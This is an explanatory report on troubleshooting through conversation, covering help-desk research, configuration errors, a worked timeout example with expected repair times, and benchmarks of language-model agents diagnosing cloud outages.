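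Matching the advice to the caller's apparent expertise makes instructions easier to follow, but a caller who sounds expert may still have misread the screen. Poole and colleagues also describe a 1995 study in which Pentland observed that technicians often had to work from a fragile and sometimes inaccurate account. Technicians could ask callers to describe the problem in their own words, have them read out what was on the screen, or obtain log files. Reading from the screen leaves less room for interpretation than a free description, and a complete log file leaves even less.

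Troubleshooters at the printer company often asked customers to repeat steps they said they had already taken. O'Neill and colleagues explain that they did this partly for organisational reasons and partly as a precaution, since a customer might have done only half of a step. To avoid an argument, a troubleshooter might add something new to the repeated step, such as cleaning the sensors while looking for stuck paper. Similarly, if a user says they have already changed the timeout, an assistant could ask them to restart the job and paste the first lines of the new log, which is less irritating than being asked to change the timeout again.

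*Not That Button but the Other* (Beldad and Steehouder, 2012) examined 25 help-desk calls in the Netherlands between people speaking English as a foreign language. It distinguishes non-understanding, where the listener notices the difficulty, from misunderstanding, where neither side does. "Where do I find them?" was a case of non-understanding, and the troubleshooter had to explain once more. A customer who had confidently read out the wrong counter would have misunderstood, and the call would have continued on a false reading. Besides weak English, incomplete information and wrong inferences from what the other person had said were also important sources of trouble, and both can occur between native speakers.

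One remedy is for the call-taker to read the problem description back to the caller. Poole and colleagues cite a study by Houtkoop and others at a Dutch bank, where call-takers began doing this after writing down each description. The descriptions became more accurate and complete.

Reading back tests only whether the helper has understood the caller. Helpers may rarely ask whether the caller has understood them. Robles recorded visits to a university help desk in the American Midwest and divided the talk about defining the problem into 510 segments. Helpers asked 77 questions to learn or confirm what users needed and what had happened to them. Only 9 segments were questions about whether the listener had followed, and 2 of those came from helpers. The visits were face to face, so a helper could often see a misunderstanding on the screen, and most instructions came after this part of the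 conversation. A remote assistant has more need to ask whether the user has followed.

Robles also compared 12 visits that users rated above average with 6 that they rated below average. The better-rated visits contained significantly more talk in total, 363 of the 510 segments, but no single way of talking was significantly more common in them. The statistical test assumed that each group would otherwise have produced half of the talk, even though the better-rated group had twice as many visits. Those visits averaged only slightly more talk, about 30 segments each compared with 24.5 for the others. The ratings were also close together, since users gave even the below-average visits 5.33 out of 6. The study is weak evidence that longer conversations satisfy users, and it didn't test whether they lead to better repairs.

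### An administrator who reported one port out of two

Expert users can be unreliable sensors too. For *Distributed Cognition and Joint Activity in Computer-System Administration*, Maglio, Kandogan and Haber spent five days observing administrators who ran web systems for business customers. In one fault they describe, an administrator was adding a second copy of a program outside a firewall, and it had to exchange messages with a controlling program inside. He told the new copy to listen for those messages on port 7137. But he had misunderstood what the port setting meant, and had asked for the firewall to allow traffic on that port only in the opposite direction.

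The error message, "Cannot reach server", didn't name the server and appeared at a later step than the one that had caused it. After more than an hour, the administrator contacted the software's technical support. The technician, who had no access to the machines, asked in chat which of two ports was listening. The administrator's screen listed both 7137 and 7234, among about twenty others. He said to himself, "This is the problem!", then changed his mind and reported only 7234.

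Maglio and colleagues conclude that the administrator filtered the list according to his mistaken idea of how the ports worked. He left out the one fact that could have exposed the mistake. The technician then asked whether he had the manual. The administrator took this as a sign of ignorance and soon stopped replying.

A colleague who could log in to the same servers found the fault by looking for himself. He told the administrator the correct port number, but the two argued about it in chat messages. The administrator gave way only during a phone call, when the colleague said that their assumption about how the software worked had been wrong. Solving the problem took two and a half hours and involved eight people or groups.

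This is only one episode, and the technician might have overlooked port 7137 even in a complete list. Still, asking for the unedited output would have taken little time. Copying a long list into a chat window was awkward in that system, which may be partly why the administrator shortened it. The argument with the colleague also suggests that when a user rejects a well-supported finding, the assistant should ask how they think the system works instead of repeating it.

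### The port test on the wrong machine

We can calculate how much is lost when a report about the nightly job is unreliable. Suppose one user in five runs the port test on the wrong machine, whose traffic to the database doesn't pass through the firewall. These users always report that the port is open. Suppose also that the mistake is equally likely whatever the real cause.

The firewall is the cause in 35% of cases. In four fifths of those, or 28% of all cases, the user correctly reports a blocked port and goes straight to the 20-minute firewall repair. In the remaining 7%, the user wrongly reports an open port. Users report an open port in 72% of all cases, which includes this 7%, the 45% caused by a misread unit and the 20% caused by an overloaded database.

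After an "open" report, the best order is to correct the setting, then relieve the database and only then look at the firewall. The firewall repair now has a lower ratio of probability to cost than the database repair, 0.07 ÷ 20 against 0.20 ÷ 40. Everyone in this group tries the 5-minute fix, 27% of all users go on to the 40-minute one, and 7% need the firewall repair as well:

3 + 0.28 × 20 + 0.72 × 5 + 0.27 × 40 + 0.07 × 20 = 24.4 minutes

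Trying the fixes without any test takes 24 minutes, so the test now does slightly more harm than good. With reliable reports it took 21.25 minutes. Now suppose that one extra minute spent confirming the machine makes every report reliable. The test then takes 4 minutes instead of 3, and the total is:

4 + 0.35 × 20 + 0.65 × 5 + 0.20 × 40 = 22.25 minutes

| Real cause | Probability | Repairs only | Test, machine not confirmed | Test, machine confirmed |
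|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: setting read in milliseconds | 45% | 5 minutes | 8 minutes | 9 minutes |
| B: firewall block, user would pick the right machine | 28% | 25 minutes | 23 minutes | 24 minutes |
| B: firewall block, user would pick the wrong machine | 7% | 25 minutes | 68 minutes | 24 minutes |
| C: overloaded database | 20% | 65 minutes | 48 minutes | 49 minutes |
| Average | | 24 minutes | 24.4 minutes | 22.25 minutes |

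Nearly all the damage comes from the 7% of cases in which a false "open" leads the user to spend 40 minutes working on the database. The 68-minute figure also holds only if the assistant returns to the firewall as soon as the other fixes have failed. If it treats the "open" report as proof, it will have no causes left to suggest at that point.

Even if mistakes are much rarer, spending a minute to confirm the machine saves time on average, as long as more than about 6% of users would otherwise pick the wrong one. Without confirmation, the test takes longer on average than going straight to repairs if more than about 17% of users would pick the wrong machine. With confirmation, testing before or after the 5-minute fix makes little difference to the average time, which is 22.2 minutes when the user tries the fix first.

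The confirmation has to produce evidence, so the assistant should ask the user to run a command that prints the machine's name and to paste the output with the test result. Asking "Are you on the right server?" would achieve little, because a user who has logged in to the wrong one will probably say yes.

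## Configuration errors and the misread setting

A user can run the right command on the right machine, paste the complete output and still mislead the assistant, because the user may misunderstand what a setting means in the software. The misread unit in the nightly job is an example. How hard an assistant should look for such misunderstandings depends partly on how common they are.

### How often a setting is at fault

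Configuration problems accounted for 27% of all support cases at a large US storage company and 31% of the high-severity ones, according to *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2015). The figures come from *An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems* (Yin, Ma and colleagues, 2011), which examined 546 configuration errors, 309 from a commercial storage system and 237 from four open-source systems. Depending on the system, 70% to 85.5% of the errors were mistakes in setting a parameter, a named value that controls how a program behaves.

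Between 38% and 54% of the parameter mistakes broke a rule about format or permitted values, so an automatic checker could have caught them. The rest were legal values that had the wrong effect. A timeout of 30 milliseconds would be a mistake of this kind, and no checker would flag it.

If about 80% of configuration problems are parameter mistakes and half of those involve legal values, roughly one support case in ten at the storage company came from a legal but wrong setting. Misread units account for only some of those cases, and Yin and colleagues don't give a separate figure for them. The 25% prior for a misread unit in the nightly job therefore looks high for a job picked at random. If that prior were 10%, and the other two were scaled up to match, the probabilities after seeing the log line would be 21% for a misread unit, 50% for a firewall block and 29% for an overloaded database.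 Correcting the setting would still be the best first fix.

Asking whether the job has ever worked with this setting is quick and can nearly settle whether a misread unit caused the failure. In every system that Yin and colleagues studied, more than half of the errors appeared when someone used a program or feature for the first time. In the storage system, about a third appeared in a setup that had worked before. If the nightly job ran last week with the same 30 and no unit, a misread unit can hardly explain the failure unless someone has since edited the setting or upgraded the software.

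The software's messages identified the faulty setting in only 7% to 15.5% of cases. The true rate is probably higher, because users who get a clear message can often fix the setting without calling anyone.

### Units that change within one program

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2013) argue in *Do Not Blame Users for Misconfigurations* that software design invites many of the wrong settings that developers often treat as the user's fault. They analysed the source code of seven server systems and counted the units that time settings use.

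| System | Microseconds | Milliseconds | Seconds | Minutes | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial storage system | 2 | 10 | 53 | 12 | 4 |
| Apache | 0 | 1 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| MySQL | 2 | 2 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| PostgreSQL | 1 | 12 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenLDAP | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| VSFTP | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Squid | 1 | 6 | 33 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 197 settings, 143 (73%) use seconds, so a user who assumes seconds will usually be right. In PostgreSQL, that assumption holds for only 9 of 23 settings. The storage system reduces the risk by putting the unit in some setting names, such as "takeover.sec", and requiring a unit suffix for some values. None of the open-source systems put units in setting names.

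Including the unit in a setting doesn't always help. When the researchers set one size in the storage system to "512MB", the software ignored the suffix and used its default unit, which made the value 512 gigabytes. Several of the systems convert text to numbers with functions that can drop whatever follows the digits without reporting an error. In such a program, changing the nightly job's setting from 30 to 30s would have no effect.

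Xu and colleagues (2013) also entered wrong values on purpose to test how the systems handled them. They found 743 cases in which the software did not report the error. In 378 of these, the software silently changed the value, and in 221 it silently ignored the value. Squid, a web proxy, treated "yes" and "enable" as "off" because it recognised only "on". The value in a configuration file is therefore weak evidence of the value the software is using.

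Some developers fixed these problems quickly, while others saw no need to. One replied, "Most users never adjust these values. Those who do, read the code." That can leave support staff to track down users' mistakes. In one case at the storage company, a customer had typed capital letters in a name that allowed only lower case. Two documents explained the rule, but finding the error took over 75 rounds of communication and ten collections of system logs.

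### Settings that nobody has touched

A user may also have no belief about a setting. Xu and colleagues (2015) looked at the settings of many thousands of the storage system's customers. Of the system's 412 parameters, 54% had each been changed by fewer than 1% of customers, and only 6% had each been changed by most customers.

Leaving a setting alone can be a mistake. In a sample of configuration errors from four systems, between 17.5% and 53% occurred because the user had kept a default that didn't suit the environment. Another 17% to 48.5% of all the configuration issues in the study came from people who couldn't find or set the parameter they needed. An assistant that asks "What did you set the timeout to?" will learn little from someone who never set it, but asking what timeout value is in use also covers defaults.

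### Language models that look for the faulty setting

*Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026) tested nine models on faulty network configurations, giving them either the whole network's configuration or only the files that contained the fault. The best models almost always did better with the whole configuration, although most of it was irrelevant. This fits Yin and colleagues' finding that 12% to 30% of parameter mistakes were inconsistencies between settings, which nobody can see from one line. When the user can safely share a complete file, the assistant should ask for it instead of just the setting it suspects.

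Another design starts from the user's complaint. The agent in *AI-Driven Trouble Ticket Generation and Misconfiguration Diagnosis in Enterprise Systems* uses a small language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, to ask follow-up questions, and it extracts symptoms from the answers. It then compares the wording of the symptoms with a list of configuration variables, such as port numbers and network addresses. The closest matches are the first suspects. Automated tests then raise or lower the level of suspicion for each variable until one variable's level crosses a threshold.

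The evaluation used 75 faults in emulated company networks, with complaints written to sound like those of ordinary users. When the software began with the tests the conversation had suggested, it found the faulty variable in 93% of cases and needed 3.2 tests on average, compared with more than nine when it began with its standard tests. The exact reported figure, 92.86%, does not match any whole number of successes out of 75, so the result may rest on fewer cases.

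The software's first diagnosis was a wrong variable in 7% of cases when the user's account was given the middle of three weights, compared with 27% at the lowest weight and 13% at the highest. If the user described irrelevant symptoms, testing still led to the fault but took more tests.

The evaluation counted tests but not the user's time. The agent asked 375 questions, or five per fault, while the testing software usually finished within 20 seconds without asking any. A user who needs ten seconds per answer would spend 50 seconds on each fault, which is more time than fewer tests could usually save. The questions are more worthwhile when a person has to run every test by hand, as in the nightly job.

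### How people establish that they understand each other

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) compares conversation to a piano duet, in which the players must choose the same piece and keep time with each other. Both kinds of coordination depend on common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the partners share. Grounding is how they add to it. What one person presents becomes common ground once the other gives enough evidence of understanding it. An "uh huh" can be enough, as can a reply that makes sense only if the listener has understood.

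How much evidence is enough depends on the purpose and on the effort needed to get it. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan notes that people writing emails or letters ground larger portions at once than people who are talking, because each exchange takes more effort. An assistant in a chat window may likewise send six instructions and receive a single "done", which doesn't show which of the six the user understood. The printer troubleshooter took the same risk when she asked for a test copy and the image counts together.

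In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) used a model to label the turns in two collections of conversations with AI assistants and one in which a person played the assistant. The AI assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, while their users did so in 6%. But the people playing the assistant also asked in only 2% of their turns, so asking rarely isn't in itself a weakness of language models.

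Users corrected the AI assistant or rephrased their request in about 23% of their turns, compared with about 7% when the assistant was human. The AI assistants also gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. The tasks differed between the AI and human collections, which may explain part of these gaps.

Shaikh and colleagues then built a test from 1,740 real requests, some of which called for a clarifying or follow-up question. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, which are now old, responded appropriately 23% of the time on average, below the 33% expected from random choice. They responded correctly to 96% of the requests that needed no question, but to only 2% of those that did. Even a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, reached 54% when a separate predictor told it when to ask, so part of the problem was recognising when a question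 was needed.

Asking more questions doesn't fully solve the problem, however. *Is That Clear?* (2026) points out that clarifying questions may make users feel understood even if the information they receive is wrong.

### Checking without condescension

The simplest check is to restate the setting with its unit:

> "So the job should give up after 30 seconds?"

Asking the user to confirm the setting, like reading a problem description back to a caller, can reveal that the assistant has misunderstood the user, who may have meant 30 minutes. But if the user says yes, the assistant still learns nothing about how the software interprets the number, so the probabilities stay the same, as they did after the user's first remark.

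An assistant can learn more by asking what the user wants the setting to do, which only the user can tell it. Someone who replies "I want it to keep trying until the database is free" may need a retry setting instead of a longer timeout. In 18% to 38% of the real parameter errors that Xu and colleagues (2013) sampled, the setting obeyed the software's rules but didn't do what the user intended.

Medicine has a related method called teach-back, in which a clinician asks patients to explain in their own words what they are going to do. The clinician usually presents it as a test of the explanation, saying, "I want to be sure I explained this clearly." Before a risky step, an assistant could ask the user to say which file they will edit and what they will do if the job fails again. A user who can only repeat the instruction word for word may not have understood it. But teach-back, like restating,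 can miss an error, because a user can explain the plan perfectly and still have the unit wrong.

To find out what the software is doing, the assistant has to ask for the value in use:

> "This program counts some timeouts in milliseconds. Could you run this command and paste what it prints?"

In PostgreSQL, the SHOW command displays a statement timeout set to 30 with no unit as "30ms". The user should run it through the same kind of connection the job uses, since the value can differ between connections. If the software has no command for displaying active settings, the assistant can ask for something the user can't supply from memory, such as the exact line from the configuration file and the first log lines after a restart.

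The request above is also less likely to offend than "Are you sure it's in seconds?", which questions the user's competence. The reason it gives for running the command is about the software and applies to experts as much as beginners, because neither can tell from the number 30 alone which unit the program uses.

### When checking the unit saves time

Suppose a check shows for certain whether the software reads the nightly job's setting in milliseconds. In 45% of cases it does, and the user makes the same 5-minute correction as before. In the other 55%, the user skips a correction that would have failed. The average saving is:

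0.55 × 5 = 2.75 minutes

The check is therefore worthwhile only if it takes less than 2.75 minutes. Reading timestamps in a log the user has already pasted takes none of the user's time. Printing the value in use may take a minute, which reduces the expected total from 24 minutes to 22.25. If the user has to wait ten minutes for a colleague with access, the assistant should suggest the correction straight away. A question that only sometimes identifies the unit, such as whether the user typed "30" or "30s", saves less than 2.75 minutes on average.

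The unit check works well together with the port test, assuming that the user runs the test on the right machine. If the user spends a minute checking the unit and runs the 3-minute port test only when the unit is correct, the expected time is:

1 + 0.45 × 5 + 0.55 × 3 + 0.35 × 20 + 0.20 × 40 = 19.9 minutes

This is shorter than the 21.25 minutes for the port test alone. With the port test available, the unit check is worth up to 2.35 minutes, slightly less than before, because avoiding each failed repair now takes less time.

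Checking can also save time after a fix has failed. Suppose the software ignores the "s" in 30s in one in ten of the cases where the unit is the fault. The job fails again, and an assistant that considers cause A eliminated sends the user to the firewall and then the database, wasting 60 minutes. This happens in 4.5% of all cases, so it adds 2.7 minutes to the average. Printing the value in use whenever the first fix fails takes a minute, so it would add only 0.6 minutes to the average and prevent these unnecessary checks.

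### When a wrong fix does damage

If the software ignores suffixes, the user might correct the setting by entering 30000. That is right if the program counts in milliseconds, but if it counts in seconds, the job could wait more than eight hours before timing out.

Suppose finding and stopping the stuck job takes 20 minutes whenever the unit was not the fault. A wrong correction then wastes 25 minutes instead of 5, so the check saves an average of 0.55 × 25 = 13.75 minutes, which makes even the ten-minute wait for a colleague worthwhile. If finding and stopping the job took more than about 21 minutes and no check were possible, the user should start with the firewall, although repairing it takes four times as long as correcting the setting.

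Repair time doesn't measure all the damage a configuration error can do. Xu and colleagues (2015) describe users of Hadoop, a system for storing and processing large data sets, who had left the storage location at its default, a folder for temporary files. The users lost their data when about a dozen machines restarted. Restarting is among the most routine suggestions in technical support, but here it would have been safe only after someone had checked a setting that the users had never changed.

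## Cloud outages diagnosed from logs, metrics and traces

So far, the user has had to run every test on the nightly job. An assistant with access to a company's monitoring system can run many tests itself within seconds. Suppose it can print the timeout value in use and try the database's port from the job's own server. It then knows which of the three causes is at work before it suggests a repair, and the average time is simply the average length of the right repair:

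0.45 × 5 + 0.35 × 20 + 0.20 × 40 = 17.25 minutes

This is 6.75 minutes less than trying fixes without tests and 2.65 minutes less than having the user run the same two checks. More tests can't shorten it, because all the remaining time is repair work.

Researchers have tested such assistants on outages in cloud software, where data is plentiful but the cause can still be hard to find.

### What logs, metrics and traces record

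Telemetry is the data a system produces about its own operation. *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds: logs, metrics and traces. Metrics are measurements repeated over time, such as processor use or response time. Traces show how the parts of a system call one another while handling a request. For the nightly job, the log holds the timeout line, a metric would show how busy the database was, and a trace would show how long the job waited for it.

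Logs, metrics and traces mostly record effects. A metric can show that a disk filled up, but not that someone had turned off the script that cleans it. The effects may also appear far from the fault. Many cloud applications consist of microservices, small programs that call one another over a network, so a fault in one can cause errors in several others. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ticket-booking application whose payments fail. The payment service depends on an order service, whose log shows that the database is rejecting changes because it is in read-only mode. An agent that reads only the payment service's log may never find this out.

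Sometimes the telemetry doesn't reveal the cause. When Xu and colleagues prepared their benchmark, three experienced engineers checked by hand whether the telemetry for 412 recorded failures led to the recorded cause. The team discarded 77 of them (19%) because data was missing, no cause was visible or the data pointed to a different cause. They don't give separate figures for these reasons, and some of the failures may have been labeled with the wrong cause. Logs alone can leave out far more. Most of the timeout bugs that Dai and colleagues studied produced no error message.

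An agent can also mistake silence or missing data for a sign of health. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined 154 failed diagnoses by one agent. It had made this mistake in 30% of the failures with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 44% of those with Qwen3.5-Plus.

This can be misleading, as with the nightly job. Suppose an overloaded database writes slow-query warnings nine times in ten, and the other two causes never produce them. If the assistant searches the database's log and finds no warnings, the probability of an overload falls from 20% to 2.4%. But suppose that in half of all overloads, the database is too busy to write anything to its log. Finding no warnings then lowers the probability only to 12%. The assistant can check whether the log contains any lines from that night. If it does, the probability of an overload falls to about 1.2%, because the database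 was not too busy to write. If it contains none, that is evidence of an overload.

### OpenRCA and later tests

Finding the fault behind an outage is called root cause analysis, or RCA. The OpenRCA benchmark contains 335 failures from a telecom database, a bank and an online market, with more than 68 gigabytes of telemetry. For each failure, the model receives a half-hour time window and must identify one or more of the component that failed, the time the failure began and the reason it happened. An answer earns a point only if every requested item is correct, with a tolerance of one minute for the time. The model also receives lists of all possible components and reasons, which would not be available in a real incident.

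In the first results, from January 2025, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved only 11.3% of the cases when it could write and run code to search the telemetry. It solved 5.4% when it instead received a sample of the metrics that engineers had identified as helpful. When it could run code, it correctly answered 16.8% of the questions about one item, 9.1% of those about two and none of those about all three.

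Scores have since risen. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) reports that the strongest previously published results came from RCAFlow, which turns troubleshooting documents into workflows. With DeepSeek-V3, RCAFlow solved 34% to 47% of cases, depending on the system being diagnosed, but only 10% to 16% without its knowledge base. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* page lists 34.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Both models have stronger successors, but *DataTrace* (November 2026) still reports that strong models solve well under half of cases.

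Knowledge of the particular system seems to matter a great deal. Gopal and Krishnan gave GPT-5.2 the same extracted evidence in every condition and varied only the accompanying rules, which described how to tell one fault from another in the market system. Without rules, the model solved 14.1% of cases. It solved 35.9% with rules derived from its failures on a different installation of the system, 24.4% with rules the researchers had built with a coding assistant's help, and 19.2% with rules based only on the names of faults and measurements.

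*ITBench-AA* (2026), a newer test from Artificial Analysis and IBM, has 59 incidents on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. A model scores zero on an attempt if it misses any root cause. If it finds them all, each wrong cause it adds lowers its score. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47% in May, and GPT-5.6 Sol leads a later list from Artificial Analysis with 56.2%.

An average score may not show which agent would work best in a particular company. In *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, Hu (2026) chose between root cause analysis methods by their scores on all systems except one, then compared them on the system left out. This picked the worse method for up to 5 of 11 systems, with a loss of up to 24.8 percentage points.

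### Correct answers with missing evidence

A benchmark that checks only the final answer can give full marks for a faulty diagnosis. In an example from the original OpenRCA paper, an agent only had to name the component of a bank's system that had failed. It correctly named a server called Tomcat01 and earned the point, even though it blamed lost network packets and the recorded cause was network delay. An engineer who relied on its explanation would have investigated the wrong problem.

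*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark's successor, tests for this using 500 failures that researchers caused on purpose, so they could trace each one forwards from the known fault to the symptom. Across 11 models, the agents named at least one correct faulty service in 76.0% of cases on average, but connected it to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5%. They found the exact set of root causes in 20.7%.

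Wang and colleagues studied how models investigate failures. They caused 754 failures in two applications, saved what the diagnostic tools would have shown and let 11 models query the saved data. For each failure, they defined which facts an investigator would need to establish the cause. GPT-5, now an old model, found the right component and type of fault in 68% of cases on each application. But it reached nearly half of those correct diagnoses without collecting all the necessary evidence (33% of all cases on one application and 29% on the other).

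Some of these answers might have rested on valid evidence that the researchers had overlooked, so they checked 100 incomplete investigations from three models by hand. Only 5 had found such evidence. In 73, the agent had stopped at an informative error message without tracing it to the setting or resource responsible. In the other 22, the agent had guessed between several causes that still fitted the evidence.

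Stopping the diagnosis after finding a telling log message saves time and can work well on familiar faults, but it fails when the logs contain nothing distinctive. In the hardest cases on the ticket-booking application, the researchers had degraded its performance without leaving an explicit clue, and individual services could look healthy. GPT-5 solved almost none of these cases, compared with nearly 90% of the easier ones.

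Agents also commit to a cause before looking at the relevant data. Gopal and Krishnan report that the OpenRCA agent often left some files unopened and tended to choose the first anomaly it found. Lu and colleagues describe a run in which an agent reached the faulty service but didn't inspect its metrics, then went back to the service with the visible symptoms and named it as the cause.

An assistant can consider the right cause during an investigation and still name the wrong one. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026) reports that Qwen3.7-Plus had considered the true cause in 84% to 95% of the runs in which it gave a wrong answer. More searching would not have helped much in those runs. The paper suggests tools that look for evidence against a diagnosis, or that rank evidence by how well it separates the possible faults. When Lu and colleagues added a program that checked for common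 errors in handling evidence, accuracy rose in every configuration they tested, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points.

### Fetching more evidence or working from a fixed report

Lu and colleagues also compared nine agents, all using Qwen3.5-Plus, on 500 failures. The best results came from agents that kept querying the telemetry as new evidence arrived.

| Agent | How it investigates | Correct service named |
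|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Queries again as evidence comes in | 79.6% |
| ThinkDepth.ai | Queries again as evidence comes in | 79.2% |
| AIQ | Queries again as evidence comes in | 77.6% |
| TaskWeaver | Follows a fixed plan | 65.2% |
| RCLAgent V2 | Checks each part of a trace separately | 53.4% |
| GoS | Fixes its hypotheses at the start and retrieves data at most three times | 48.2% |
| OpenRCA's agent | Stops as soon as it can give an answer | 46.6% |
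| OpsAgent | Reasons from data extracted beforehand | 45.8% |
| mABC | Does not go back to the evidence | 42.6% |

The agents differ in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of being able to query. The model also matters. ThinkDepth.ai reached 90.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The extra queries cost little. With Qwen3.5-Plus, the three leading agents used about 20 cents of computing per case, which is small compared with the cost of an engineer's time during an outage.

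More querying does not always improve the diagnosis. With Qwen3.5-Plus, ThinkDepth.ai averaged 51 rounds of queries in failed runs and 43 in successful ones, probably because harder cases take longer and some runs repeated themselves. In ITBench-AA, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per task and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%. Agents that investigated for too long tended to list side effects as causes.

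In *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis*, Roy, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used Microsoft incidents to compare an agent that had tools for retrieving information with strong methods that could not gather more evidence as they worked. The agent performed about as well overall but made far fewer factual errors. The researchers then worked with one Microsoft team to connect the agent to the diagnostic services that the team's engineers used.

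*SuperDRI* (Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent Microsoft system that diagnoses incidents in a cloud data warehouse, a large database service for analysing business data. The system learned from more than 1,300 past incidents which problems tend to cause others and which queries engineers used to investigate them. Given a new incident, it picks a promising query, adapts and runs it, and uses the result to choose the next one. If a line of investigation fails, it tries a different part of its records.

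The system reached a mitigation, a step meant to limit or end the problem, in more than 90% of 61 incidents it had not learned from. On average, 2.39 of its actions per incident matched those of the human engineers. The evaluation compared actions, so it doesn't show how many of the proposed mitigations would have worked.

Errors also occur in fetching evidence. In a separate evaluation, the system ran 957 queries, of which 735 (77%) succeeded at the first attempt. Of the 222 that failed, 138 returned no rows. When the system retried empty queries with a different time range, filter or table, it recovered data in 48 of 107 attempts. An empty result may therefore mean only that the query was badly chosen, and an assistant should check this before it rules out a cause.

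### What only a person can supply

These benchmarks measure how well an agent uses recorded evidence, but they don't include anyone who can answer its questions. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, a service sends requests only to programs that have two labels, and the programs have just one. The agent can find the mismatch by itself. But the records may not show whether someone added the second label to the service by mistake or forgot to add it to the programs, and the two mistakes need different repairs.

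The assistant should fetch evidence itself when the system has recorded it, the assistant has permission to read it and the query is harmless. For the nightly job, this rule divides the questions roughly as follows.

| Question | Where the answer is likely to be |
|---|---|
| What timeout value is the job using? | The running software, which the assistant can query |
| How busy was the database last night? | Metrics |
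| Can the job's server reach the database? | A test on that server, which may need a colleague's access |
| Did anyone change the firewall? | The change records, or a person if someone made the change by hand |
| Should the job wait for a busy database or give up? | The person responsible for the job |

Manual changes fall between the two groups. The assistant should read the change records before asking a specific question, such as "Did anyone edit the firewall rules by hand yesterday?" A person may also know which records to trust. For example, engineers using SuperDRI can tell it to search a different table, and it stores the advice for later incidents.

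Roy and colleagues found no significant improvement when they added people's discussions attached to incident reports. But those comments weren't answers to questions from the agent, so the result is only weak evidence about whether asking would have helped.

An assistant often has to involve someone because it lacks access. SuperDRI runs queries under the permissions of the engineer who requested them, so it can't see anything the engineer can't. Suppose the assistant in the nightly job example can read the timeout setting but can't log in to the job's server. In 45% of cases, the setting explains the failure and nobody needs to run the port test. In the rest, the probability of a firewall block is 63.6% and that of an overloaded database is 36.4%. The port test then saves an average of 0.364 × 20 = 7.3 minutes, compared with 5.75 minutes before the assistant checked the setting. By first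 checking what it can access, the assistant interrupts a colleague less often, and each interruption saves more time on average.

### What a good diagnostic request contains

"Can you check whether the database is reachable?" leaves the user to decide what to run, where to run it and what the result means. A better request would be:

> "Could you run `hostname; nc -vz -w 5 sales-db 5432` on the server that runs the nightly job, not on your laptop, and paste everything it prints? It prints the server's name, then opens and closes a connection to the database. It doesn't change any data or settings. If it connects, the firewall isn't the problem and I'll look at the database's load. If it times out, a firewall is probably blocking the job. If it prints 'refused', I'll need one more check, because either the firewall or the database could be refusing the connection."

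The request gives the exact command, where to run it, what each result means and how running it affects the system. SuperDRI stores similar details with its diagnostic steps: a query template, the group of servers to run it on, the conditions that must hold beforehand and the expected outcomes. Engineers can inspect and edit a query before running it.

Stating the possible results in advance makes it harder for the assistant to interpret any result as support for the explanation it already favours. It also reveals tests whose results wouldn't change the next step. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) includes advice on writing troubleshooting guides for AI agents, and recommends explaining how a cause produces the symptoms and which check would confirm it. The check should also rule out common alternatives and show that the suspected fault explains all the symptoms.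 For the nightly job, finding an open port meets only some of these requirements, because it rules out the firewall but doesn't show whether the database was overloaded.

The assistant should also be careful about calling a command safe. A query that only reads data can still slow down a busy database, and seven of SuperDRI's 957 queries timed out or exceeded a resource limit. Running the nightly job again is riskier, because a second run might copy the same sales into the database twice. Before asking for a rerun, the assistant should find out whether the job can safely run again, though the person who wrote it may be the only one who knows.

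## Two support systems that keep several causes in play

Several agents in the cloud tests settled on one cause while other causes still fitted the evidence. Two systems from 2026 try to prevent this by keeping a written list of possible causes and revising it after each reply. Neither can query the faulty machine, so both depend on what the user reports. Marozzo and Liò built one for mechanical, electrical and hydraulic faults. The other, Amazon's IT support system DQA, draws its list from old support tickets.

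### An interviewer, a list-keeper and a challenger

Marozzo and Liò's Solution Investigator Agent (SIA) uses one language model in three roles. The Diagnostic Reasoner presents the user with one question at a time and gives its estimate of the most likely cause. The Hypothesis Investigator keeps the list of possible causes, each with a component, a way of failing and a weight. The Counterfactual Investigator looks for an observation that would weaken the case for the leading cause.

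The running example is a water pump in an apartment that sometimes fails to start. The real cause is a worn starting capacitor, a part that helps the motor begin to turn. Suppose a blocked pipe initially ranks as the most likely cause. The Counterfactual Investigator identifies normal water flow after a successful start as evidence against a lasting blockage, and suggests a question about it. If the user confirms the normal flow, the blockage becomes less likely. The program treats the imagined observation as a fact only if the user reports it.

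The Diagnostic Reasoner receives the conversation but not the list or its weights, so it can reach a different diagnosis from the Hypothesis Investigator. If one diagnosis is a faulty pressure switch and the other a faulty capacitor, the next question has to distinguish between them. SIA might ask whether the motor hums or stays silent when it fails to start. A hum suggests that power is reaching the motor, which makes a faulty switch less likely, but a jammed motor could hum too. Even when the two diagnoses agree, the program looks for a specific alternative that no answer has yet tested.

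SIA asks only about things the user may already have noticed in ordinary use. For the nightly job, it could ask whether the job had ever worked with this setting, but it could not ask for the port test.

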